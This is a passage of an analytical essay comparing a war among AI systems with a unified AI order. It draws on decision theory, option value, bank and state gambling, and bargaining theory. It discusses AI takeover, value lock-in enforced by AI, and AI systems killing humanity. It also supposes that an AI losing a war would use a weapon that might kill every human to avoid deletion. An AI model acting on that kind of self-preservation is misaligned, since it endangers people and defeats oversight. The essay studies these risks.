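Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, suggests treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people will sometimes make choices that will probably leave them needlessly "poor and on death's door". He mentions the St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed something similar to Monton's rule in a letter of 1714.

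A threshold of 1 in 100,000 excludes both one-in-a-million chances. The unified order then leads by 4.35 to 0.5 in the reworked table, however good recovery is, and conflict keeps its lead of 5.15 in the original table, however bad the horror is.

Monton also argues that people live only once and won't face enough long shots for one to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless choices by different people, so some of the long shots will succeed. This reply is much weaker for an AI war, which humanity might face only once. It would help only if other civilisations faced similar choices. This is possible on Wilkinson's view that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers.

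A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Recovery has a 10% chance in the original table, but it could happen in many ways. If we divide it into 20,000 equally likely histories, each has a chance of only 5 in a million. All of them fall below the threshold, so the whole 10% is ignored. Beckstead and Thomas suggest fixing this by ordering the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Recovery then still counts, however finely we divide it. But close to the threshold, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

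Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either gives verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was meant to avoid or leads to circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who ignores an unlikely possibility also stops caring how bad it is. In the AI case, they would be indifferent between a one-in-a-million risk of an outcome worth −100 and the same risk of one worth −5.15 million. They would also see no reason to make the worse outcome ten times less likely, even if doing so required almost no sacrifice.

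### Probabilities nobody can measure

A lottery player can check a one-in-a-million chance by counting the tickets, but there is no similar way to check the chance that an AI war would lead to a very large gain. No AI war has happened, and people would have to observe millions of them to tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten million.

Theory can't give a reliable figure for such a small probability, because the chance that the theory is wrong is much larger. Suppose a careful model puts the chance of some horror at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true chance is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from a guess about the true chance if the model is wrong.

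The choice is also very sensitive to such guesses. If conflict adds anywhere from zero to two in a million to the chance of the −5.15 million horror, its lead could be anywhere from +5.15 to −5.15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory. One could refuse to rank the options whenever the range includes both positive and negative values, but Beckstead and Thomas warn that if infinite gains are possible, almost any choice might then be permissible.

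Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, like the odds of winning a fair lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. One could take low objective chances seriously and still round low degrees of belief down to zero. This requires choosing a threshold, which Rethink Priorities lists as an objection, but the exact choice matters little in this example. The smallest probability in the original table is 0.1%, a thousand times larger than one in a million, and any threshold between the two gives the same result.

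Rounding tiny chances down to zero is therefore reasonable here, as long as one does it for paradises and horrors alike. Someone who wanted to provoke an AI war for a one-in-a-million chance of paradise would be relying on a number nobody could check, and an opponent could cite a horror that was just as hard to rule out. But new evidence could move a possibility above the threshold. If researchers discovered a mechanism that gave an AI war a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the −5.15 million horror, that chance would be too large to round down, and it would lower conflict's expected value by 5,150.

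## Economic theory: the value of keeping choices open

New evidence could change which of the two worlds looks better, but it would be no use to people who had already committed to one. Waiting for evidence therefore has a value that a comparison of average outcomes leaves out. Economists worked out how to measure this value in the 1970s, while studying the development of wild land.

### Why irreversible acts cost more than they seem to

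Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when the value of preserving it is uncertain. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. Comparing only the average benefit of building with that of never building misses this difference. If later research shows that the land is precious, only a planner who waited can use the finding. Preservation therefore has an additional value, known as quasi-option value. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

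In Arrow and Fisher's model, option value exists even for a risk-neutral planner, who only maximises expected value. Other economists had traced it to risk aversion.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The choice about AI is clearly uncertain and at least partly irreversible, but it is much less clear that people could learn anything useful in time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the bonus for keeping options open applies more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people strongly dislike having their benefits rise and fall over time.

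### What the information would be worth

Suppose that the main unknown about an AI war is whether people could survive it, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Which one is true depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as what the weapons would do to the air and the harvests.

| Outcome | Survivable war | Unsurvivable war | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 22% | 0% | 11% |
| Bleak survival | 60% | 0% | 30% |
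| Extinction | 18% | 96% | 57% |
| Worse than extinction | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| **Expected value** | **25** | **−4** | **10.5** |

To keep the numbers round, recovery and the worst outcome are each one percentage point more likely here than in the original table, and extinction is two points less likely. These changes cancel out, so conflict is still worth 10.5 on average.

Someone who has to choose today should pick conflict, since the unified order is worth only 5.35. Someone who learns which case holds before choosing would pick conflict if the war is survivable and the unified order if it isn't. Before the news arrives, that prospect is worth

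0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5.35 = 15.175.

The information is therefore worth 15.175 − 10.5 = 4.675, almost as much as the unified order itself. All of that value comes from avoiding the unsurvivable war, because half the time the chooser gets 5.35 instead of −4.

Strictly speaking, 4.675 is the value of information. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's option value is a different quantity, though the value of information bounds it. The two are equal here because waiting hasn't caused any loss yet. Some of Hanemann's results change when a planner can develop part of the land, and an AI war could also vary in scale, from sabotage to all-out fighting.

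Real evidence would be less reliable than this. A forecast that is right 80% of the time in either case is worth only 1.775. One that is right less than about 68% of the time is worth nothing, because conflict would have the higher expected value even after an unfavorable forecast, so the chooser would pick conflict regardless.

People might also lose the choice while they wait. Let h be the probability that they still hold it when the evidence arrives, and c the cost of the delay. Waiting then gains

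4.675 × h − c.

With h at 30% and a cost of 1, the gain is about 0.4. But this formula assumes that people who lose the choice end up in an AI war anyway. If the AI systems unite instead, waiting is worth 5.35 + 9.825 × h before costs, and is better than choosing war immediately only if h is above about 52%. So someone who prefers conflict on today's evidence has much less reason to wait if the systems are about to make peace. Ruthenis's tribe lost its chance this way, because the two industrial nations could bargain with each other faster than with the tribe.

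### When only fighting would tell

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives over time, whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). People could learn some things about an AI war this way, for instance by studying how its weapons would affect crops. But if survival depends mainly on how the combatants behave once fighting starts, only a war would show whether it was survivable. People would then learn nothing by waiting, so the bonus for waiting would disappear.

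Conflict might even have the advantage. Suppose people start with a war and, if it proves unsurvivable, have a probability s of stopping it in time and settling for the unified order. Starting with the war is then worth 10.5 + 4.675 × s. People who started with the unified order would learn nothing about whether war is survivable, so breaking up the order later would be the same gamble, worth at most 10.5.

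This argument treats an AI war as an experiment, which assumes that people have some way of making the combatants stop. If the first clear sign that a war is unsurvivable is that most people are dead, s is close to zero. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would die before the truce.

### How long a unified order would last

The original table gives final outcomes, so it already includes the value of later choices. The 1% chance of recovery under a unified order covers every way people might escape it, so adding a separate option value would count those escapes twice. But 1% may be too low. If the true chance were above about 6.4%, with the added probability taken from bleak survival, the unified order would have the higher expected value. The chance of recovery depends largely on how durable such an order would be.

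Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a particular time if people had good reason until then to be unsure how it would turn out in the long run, and much less reason afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change within limits, so a society that swings for ever between boom and bust may be locked in.

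Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove many of the usual reasons regimes end. Human rulers die, they can't fully control what the next generation wants, and their institutions may stop serving their goals. An AI system could enforce a constitution without these weaknesses. In Forethought's description, a dominant power would give an AI system the goal of upholding the constitution, put it in control of the robots and AI systems that make up the army and police, and store copies in several places in case of attack. As later versions learned and changed, the power could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals, much as if the US Supreme Court could ask the framers what they had meant.

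In this account, people or governments might lock in their values, but MacAskill and Assadi think AI systems might also build such structures for themselves. Lock-in wouldn't require a single ruler, since two powers could sign a treaty that all their military and police machines enforced, as long as each could verify how the other's machines worked. The joint successor in *AI 2027* is a more extreme version of this arrangement.

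Other sources of change might also disappear. Rulers who could design their citizens' preferences wouldn't need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. A civilisation that had made nearly every possible discovery would face no more upheavals from new technology.

A regime can become permanent in stages. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and reaches advanced AI within those twenty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime can last for ever this way only if its risk of failure shrinks fast enough. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and is sure to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

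The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality leads to stability. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but people keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots". He thinks only a sudden leap by one AI system far past all the others could plausibly impose one set of values everywhere for ever, and he is sceptical of such leaps. He adds that even a power that dominated the earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

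His examples are weaker evidence against a regime run by AI systems than against a human one. Nations change partly because new generations replace old ones, and old software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed. An AI system that could copy itself exactly and control its surroundings would avoid both problems, but it probably couldn't do so at first. The years after a takeover might bring faster technological change than any human regime has had to survive, and an AI system that keeps learning doesn't remain an exact copy of itself. If a unified order is going to fail, it will probably do so early, when people are also more likely to have the skills and numbers to benefit.

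Nobody has observed a regime run by AI systems, and the case that one would last is far from settled, even among its supporters. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that events this century could shape societies for billions of years, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. That would be a very large change for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

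People would also have to gain from the collapse of a unified order. Suppose every order that left people in bleak survival eventually fell, and that people then either recovered or died out. If the earlier years of survival have no value, recovery would have to follow about 11% of the collapses for the unified order to be as good as conflict. If only 19% of these orders fell, as in the case where the risk halves each time, recovery would have to follow about 36% of the collapses. Gradual change without collapse is no more reliable, because rulers who tolerate people could stop doing so.

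### Who holds the option

Extinction closes every option that people have, but it does not follow that survival keeps those options open. Being unsure which world is better is therefore not enough reason to choose the one in which people are more likely to live. Human extinction may also leave options open for AI systems, because Forethought thinks those that killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own.

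*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticises a similar claim, that people who don't know whether humanity's future will be good should keep civilisation going because their descendants can end it later, whereas nobody could bring it back once it ended. The essay argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably have neither the power nor the will to end it. If they had both, the future would be unlikely to be so terrible. The essay recommends more work on improving the futures in which humanity survives, not extinction.

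It quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from "indifferent or malicious agents", such as misaligned AI. If decisions were left to such agents, they would make worse choices than people could make now. In another passage from the essay, Gloor makes the related point that if careful and compassionate thinkers end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures, so relying on their later judgment helps mainly in the futures that need it least. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because even these thinkers would have some risks left to reduce and would know more than people do today.

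For the AI choice, this means that h can't simply be the chance that people survive. In the example, people survive 90% of the time under the unified order but regain real influence only 1% of the time. Information worth 4.675 to someone who can act on it therefore has an expected value of 4.2 if survival is enough to act on it, but only about 0.05 if people need real influence. In the conflict world, where people survive 40% of the time and regain real influence 10% of the time, the corresponding values are 1.9 and 0.5. The information is worth more in the conflict world only if people need real influence to act on it.

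A friendly AI system could also hold the option. If it had a share in the unified order, it might later use its position to improve people's lives, even if people had no power. But the ability to reflect doesn't help without the right aims. One reader of the essay imagines AI systems that want to fill the universe with paperclips and first spend a long time considering whether to make them green or blue.

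Human control doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The same reader fears that people might accept an enormous risk of suffering for enormous gains, or severely punish outsiders and dissenters. Another reader points out that if the future stays open, people could still lose control and end up with the worst outcome.

An unsettled war has the same problem. Forethought lists competition among people, companies, countries and ideologies as one reason societies change, and a war among AI systems would preserve some of that competition. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable until the ball settles in a slot. A war would likewise keep the final division of power uncertain, but people might have no say in how that uncertainty was resolved.

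A divided world could also settle into a permanent form without any side winning. If defence became much easier than attack, each AI power could hold its territory indefinitely and lock in its own institutions, which could leave people powerless in every territory. MacAskill and Assadi think such a defensive advantage is plausible between star systems, because the distances are enormous and a defender could put up protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wanted.

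The value of conflict also depends on who can end the war. Suppose that 25 and −4 are the values of wars fought to the finish, and that a war has an even chance of ending early in a unified order if whoever controls the decision wants to stop it. People would try to stop only unsurvivable wars, so giving them control raises conflict's expected value by about 2.3. If the combatants have control and want peace for reasons unrelated to human survival, they will stop survivable and unsurvivable wars equally often. This lowers conflict's expected value by about 2.6, to 7.9, so people would be better off if the combatants could not make peace.

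People would have some control if a combatant still needed something from them, or if a friendly AI system was strong enough to insist on their safety during peace talks. Either advantage could disappear during the war.

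## Evidence from people, states and banks that gamble when losing

People who are losing sometimes take risks they would otherwise refuse, because the safe course leads to defeat anyway. Economists and political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The case for preferring a war among AI systems is similar. People would almost certainly stay powerless under a unified AI order, so they might seem to have little to lose by taking a 10% chance of regaining power. Governments, banks and individuals have often faced similar choices, though usually with much less at stake.

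### Leaders with nothing more to lose

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analyse a head of state who knows more about a foreign war than the citizens do. The citizens can't tell whether fighting was a reasonable decision, so they judge the leader by the result and remove him if he loses. This threat discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, it also gives the leader a reason to keep fighting when well-informed citizens would stop. He would lose office if he made peace, and he would lose nothing more if he fought on and suffered a worse defeat.

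Suppose, with invented figures, that the country would lose 20 by settling now. If it fights on, it has a 10% chance of winning and gaining 50, and a 90% chance of being defeated and losing 60, for an average loss of 49. The country should settle, but a leader who cares only about his office has no chance of keeping it if he settles and a 10% chance if he fights on.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even if the citizens know everything the leader knows. In their model, a leader stays in office if at least half of an influential group supports him, and each member is more likely to do so if the country does well. The leader's chance of staying in office is roughly

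Φ[√n × (s − ½)],

where n is the size of the group, s is the probability that each member supports the leader, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance rises slowly while the outcome is very bad, steeply around the point where half the group would support him, and slowly again after that.

Suppose the group has 200 members and s equals the share of the disputed prize that the country wins. A leader who expects a 45% share has about a 24% chance of keeping office. An even gamble between 35% and 55% gives the same average share but raises his chance to 39%. For a leader who expects a 55% share, a gamble of the same size lowers the chance from 76% to 61%. So the losing leader prefers to gamble and the winning one doesn't, even if neither likes risk for its own sake. The losing leader would even accept a gamble that is bad for his country. An even gamble between 25% and 55% lowers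 the average share to 40% but still gives him a 38% chance of keeping office.

Their main case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Germany's leaders had refused political reform at home, so they had only the spoils of war to offer the working class, and they feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. They also believed they couldn't win by ordinary means. The British prime minister, Lloyd George, had just demanded terms that British leaders knew Germany would reject. Germany's leaders went ahead knowing that submarine warfare would probably bring the United States into the war. It did, and within two years Germany had lost and the monarchy had fallen.

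Britain could have offered better terms to prevent the gamble. In Goemans and Fey's model, the side that is ahead makes such an offer when the war matters more to its own supporters than to its opponent's. British leaders expected to win and could satisfy their working class by extending the vote, so they preferred to let Germany gamble.

Goemans and Fey cite statistical studies that link the results of wars to leaders' hold on power, as the theory requires, but this link doesn't show how often leaders gamble because of it. Goemans and Fey consider their model hard to test statistically, because researchers would need to know what leaders expected and how much they valued each outcome. One well-documented case shows that the mechanism is plausible but doesn't show that it is common.

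An AI system that was losing a war could be in the same position as Germany's leaders. If it expected its enemies to delete it, it would have nothing more to lose by using a weapon that might also kill every human, unless it cared about people. The winning system could offer it a share of the resources in return for surrendering, but a winner that needed neither people nor a living planet might prefer to keep fighting. So the combatants in a conflict world might gamble too, and people would bear many of the losses.

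### Insolvent savings banks

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate home loans. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the federal agency that insures bank deposits, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times the reserves of the fund that insured thrift deposits.

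The government let failing thrifts stay open and hoped that interest rates would fall. It also let them hold less capital and make riskier loans, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project. Because the government insured deposits of up to $100,000, even a failing thrift could attract money by offering high interest. The owners kept the profits if the loans paid off, but the insurance fund, and eventually taxpayers, covered most of the losses if they didn't. Empire Savings and Loan in Texas grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984.

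In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, Curry and Shibut count 1,043 thrifts that the authorities closed or otherwise resolved between 1986 and 1995. The total cost was $152.9 billion, of which the public paid $123.8 billion. The total was about six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983, but gambling explains only part of the difference. Property prices also fell in several regions, some owners committed fraud, and many of the thrifts that failed later were still solvent in 1983.

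The gamblers also harmed their competitors. Insolvent thrifts in Texas bid so hard for deposits that sound banks there had to pay about half a percentage point more in interest.

DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991), in *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, followed the 300 largest thrifts that were short of capital at the end of 1979. Ten years later, only 13% had rebuilt their capital. Regulators had closed 25%, another 30% had merged with other institutions, and 32% were still operating with too little capital.

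The thrifts that recovered had generally been more cautious than the others. In the first half of the 1980s they grew by 28% a year, compared with 37% for those that never recovered. By 1985 they held fewer land loans and junk bonds and relied less on large deposits that customers could withdraw quickly. The riskier portfolios of the unsuccessful thrifts didn't earn significantly more income.

This doesn't prove that caution caused the recoveries, since some thrifts may have taken bigger risks because they were already failing. But DeGennaro and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart from their 1979 accounts, so the gamblers probably weren't much worse off at the start. For the thrifts as a group, taking more risk doesn't seem to have been a good way to recover, even though it could be profitable for their owners.

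Many troubled banks don't gamble. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, studied distressed banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. These banks tended to reduce risk by slowing their lending, issuing shares, cutting dividends and lowering the interest they paid on deposits. They did so to a similar extent in both periods, despite quite different regulations. The 2020 version of the paper, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, mentions several possible restraints, including managers' own incentives and the value of a bank's charter, its licence to operate. A bank with a valuable charter has something to lose even when it is in serious trouble, and people would also have something to lose if they could live decently under AI rule.

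### Choices between losses

Individuals with no such conflict of interest also take more risks when all their options look like losses. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four-fifths took the certain gain, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% gambled, although the gamble's average loss was 200 larger.

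People don't always gamble when they face a loss. In another problem, 83% of respondents preferred losing 5 for certain to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, much as people buy insurance. Gambling is most attractive when the alternative is a large loss that is certain or nearly certain, and a unified AI order might look like that kind of loss.

The choices were hypothetical and involved money, but the findings have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced the results for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller than in the original.

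Tversky and Kahneman also told participants that a disease would kill 600 people unless someone acted. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% chose the gamble. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), a project that repeated well-known experiments with 36 groups of participants, found the same effect at roughly half its original strength.

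The same effect could influence the choice about AI. People who compare a unified AI order with the freedom they have today would see a nearly certain loss, which makes gambling on war attractive. If they compared it with extinction instead, they would see a nearly certain rescue and the gamble would look reckless, even though life under the order would be the same. Someone who favours war could test that preference by imagining being born under AI rule, with a safe life and no political power, and asking whether they would start a war with a 60% chance of extinction or worse to escape it. If they would not, they may be reacting to the loss of what people have now rather than to how bad life without it would be.

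### When the safe option means starvation

Gambling when losing is sometimes the best way to survive, rather than a bias or a way of exploiting other people. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive a cold night. One patch always provides 8 units, and another provides either 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both patches average 8 units, but the bird will certainly starve if it chooses the steady one and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. On a warmer night, when it needs only 6 units, the steady patch guarantees survival, while choosing the variable one still carries a 50% chance of starving.

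Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. An animal that cares only about surviving the night should prefer a variable food supply when the average supply wouldn't keep it alive, and a steady one when it would. In early experiments, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that juncos, small North American songbirds, switched between the two roughly as the rule predicts. But in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (2013), Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed three decades of research and found little support for the rule, so many animals apparently don't follow it.

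For the bird on the cold night, 8 units are no better than 4, because it dies either way. The AI choice is similar under the strict version of Maxipok, where no outcome short of recovery has any value. But people in bleak survival would still be alive, so their situation is like the bird's only if that life is worth almost nothing.

### Who pays when the gamble fails

A losing leader or an insolvent banker can gain from a bad gamble because other people bear most of the losses. Humanity as a whole could not pass the losses from an AI war on to anyone else. If all people made the choice together, they would have no reason to accept a gamble that was bad for them on average, and their decision would depend on how much they would give up by taking it.

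If b is the value of bleak survival in the example, conflict is better only when

0.59 × b < 9 − 0.9 = 8.1,

so b has to be below about 13.7, or 13.7% of the value of recovery. This is how low the floor has to be before the gamble is sound. A risk-averse person would set it lower still, or refuse the gamble altogether.

The threshold depends heavily on the odds. If conflict had a 20% chance of leading to recovery, with the chance of extinction adjusted to compensate, the gamble would make sense for any b below about 31. At a 5% chance, b would have to be below about 5.3, so even people with very little to lose should refuse the gamble if the chance of recovery is low enough.

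Humanity doesn't make decisions as a single person. A president or the head of an AI company might have far more influence over the outcome than anyone else, and would also lose far more power under a unified AI order. Suppose most people value bleak survival at 20, which makes the unified order better for them, by 18.7 to 15. A leader who considers his own life worthless without his position would value bleak survival at zero and prefer conflict, by 9 to 0.9. He might then sabotage a peace between AI systems, for much the same reason Germany's leaders sent out their submarines. Old or seriously ill people who cared only about themselves might also be too willing to gamble, since they would have few years of safety to lose.

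So the objection about other people's losses still holds when the whole species is at stake, because it applies to whichever people make the decision. Their judgment deserves more trust if they would live under the unified order on the same terms as everyone else, and less if a war might restore them to power.

### Start-ups and the size of a bet

New companies that would otherwise fail often follow the advice to take wild risks. According to a well-known business story, the founder of the delivery company FedEx once took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas after a lender refused a loan. He won $27,000 at blackjack, which paid a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company running for another week. FedEx was about to run out of money, so it had little to lose. The usual advice for a company that will soon be profitable is to avoid betting a large part of the business, even at favourable odds.

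The story is famous partly because FedEx survived. Founders who lost their last $5,000 rarely appear in business books. People can also recover from a start-up's failure in a way that they couldn't recover from human extinction. If an investor backs a hundred companies that each have an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is less than 1 in 30,000. The employees of a failed company can find other jobs, and its customers can go elsewhere. But there is only one humanity, and if it dies out in an AI war, nobody will be left to benefit from a better result elsewhere.

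Having many gamblers also increases the danger when a single failure can ruin everyone. If ten AI companies each take an independent 10% risk of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If ten start-ups each take the same risk of bankruptcy, the most likely outcome is that one fails and the other nine survive.

Scott Alexander's essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023) makes a related argument using the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, and each bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it. Someone who bets everything ten times in a row multiplies their money by about 58 on average, but has a 94% chance of ending with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, they would bet half their money each time. In the median case, they would then win eight of the ten bets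 and finish with about 6.4 times their starting money.

Alexander thinks society should take many good bets on new technology, but that developing a technology which could destroy the world means staking everything at once. Readers objected that the Kelly criterion doesn't show that maximising expected value is wrong, because it gives the best bet only for someone who values money logarithmically. Some also thought AI development could be split into many small bets, with a pause after each to look at the results.

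The Kelly criterion gives little help in choosing between a unified AI order and an AI war. It is a rule for deciding how much to stake, and people can't stake half of humanity on the war and keep the rest safe. Both options also carry some chance of extinction, so if total ruin counts as the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, both are infinitely bad. The rule also assumes repeated bets, which permanent subjection would prevent as surely as extinction would. Kelly's reasoning gives much better support for keeping control in the first place.

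### Misjudging the alternative

The most common mistake in arguments for a desperate gamble is misjudging how bad things would be without it. A founder who wrongly thinks the company is doomed may destroy a business that would have recovered. A leader whose career is ending may wrongly believe that his country is finished too.

In January 1917, Germany's leaders had good reasons for pessimism and believed that delay would help their enemies, but they had less need to hurry than they thought. Revolution overthrew the tsar of Russia, one of their main enemies, in March, and Russia left the war within a year. The United States entered in April, after the submarine campaign began. Nobody can know whether Germany would have obtained a better peace by waiting.

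Waiting can also be a mistake. In the early 1980s, many American officials thought the thrifts' insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. They underestimated how bad the thrifts' position was, and by waiting, they gave the owners more time to gamble. Whether to wait therefore depends on an honest estimate of what happens otherwise.

In the AI example, the unified order leads by 11.7 to 11.4 if bleak survival is worth 8 instead of 5 and the chance of recovery under the order is 5% instead of 1%, with the chance of bleak survival reduced by the same four percentage points. Both estimates concern life under a kind of government that nobody has seen, so errors of this size would be hard to notice.

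A drastic plan can be a bad idea even when the alternative really is terrible. In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought AI was very likely to kill humanity, warned readers against treating despair as a reason for extreme or unethical schemes, which he expected to fail and often to make things worse. He also criticised people who adopt a convenient but unlikely assumption because their plan needs it, since after a few such assumptions they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one.

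A plan to benefit from an AI war could easily go wrong this way. It might require that people survive the fighting, that one of the combatants comes to need their help, and that this combatant keeps its promises after winning. If the first has a 40% chance and each of the others has a 30% chance given the steps before it, the plan has a 3.6% chance of success. Unless people had other ways to recover, that would be below the 4.85% needed to justify conflict in the example, even if bleak survival really is worth only 5.

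## Bargaining theory: why AI systems might fight, and outcomes worse than extinction

A war among AI systems can help people only if it happens, and the systems have a strong reason to avoid it. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to settle on the division they expect the war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is that wars keep happening even though fighting is always wasteful.

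### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than war.

More generally, suppose A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

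p − c_A and p + c_B.

An AI system with a 70% chance of beating its rival, in a war that costs each side 10% of the prize, should accept any share above 60%. The rival should be willing to concede up to 80%. Such a range always exists if war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling. Risk aversion widens it.

So conflicting aims aren't enough to explain a war, and neither is the lack of a higher authority. Fearon points out that the lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose to.

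### Why bargaining can still fail

One reason is that each side has secrets. Suppose two AI systems are dividing a prize of 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. A doesn't know whether B is weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A weak B would accept 10, but a strong B would hold out for 50. A can offer 50 and be sure of peace, or offer 10 and keep 90 if B turns out to be weak. If B is strong, the low offer leads to a war worth 30 − 20 = 10 to A. If A thinks B has a 60% chance of being weak, the low offer is worth

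0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58,

which is better than a certain 50. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of war.

B could prevent the war by proving its strength, but just claiming to be strong wouldn't help, because a weak B would make the same claim. Fearon argues that secrets cause wars only when combined with this incentive to bluff. Two fully rational parties with the same information should agree about who would probably win. If they disagree, the range of splits both would accept can disappear. In his $100 example, this happens once each side puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

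In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind between AI systems and people, because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. Most of these reasons would also apply to a war between two AI systems, though the two might analyse the evidence in similar ways.

Two sides can also fail to make peace because neither can trust the other's promises. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and each loses 20 if they fight. A would win 70% of the time today but only 20% of the time next year, after B has upgraded itself. Attacking now is worth 70 − 20 = 50 to A. Next year, B could get 80 − 20 = 60 by fighting, so it would never leave A more than 40. Both would do better than fighting now if B gave A a permanent share of 55, but a stronger B would have no reason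 to keep that promise, so A attacks now.

Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of striking before a rival grows stronger. He thinks AI systems could gain power unusually fast, especially if they can improve themselves. A treaty that limited self-improvement would be hard to negotiate, because any improvement it allowed would also shift the balance of power.

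Fearon gives less weight to disputes over things that are hard to divide, because the parties could take turns, pay compensation or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. But drawing lots requires another promise, to honour the result, and the loser might break it.

Another danger is that both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's commitment.

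This can happen even if both are rational. Suppose that war is worth 30 to each, as in Fearon's example. If one system demands 60 and the other yields, the first gets 60. If both yield, they split the prize equally. A system then does better by demanding 60 if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 40%, both demand 60 and they go to war. Either could promise to back down if both demanded 60, but it might fear that its rival would exploit the promise by demanding more.

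### Preferences for conflict

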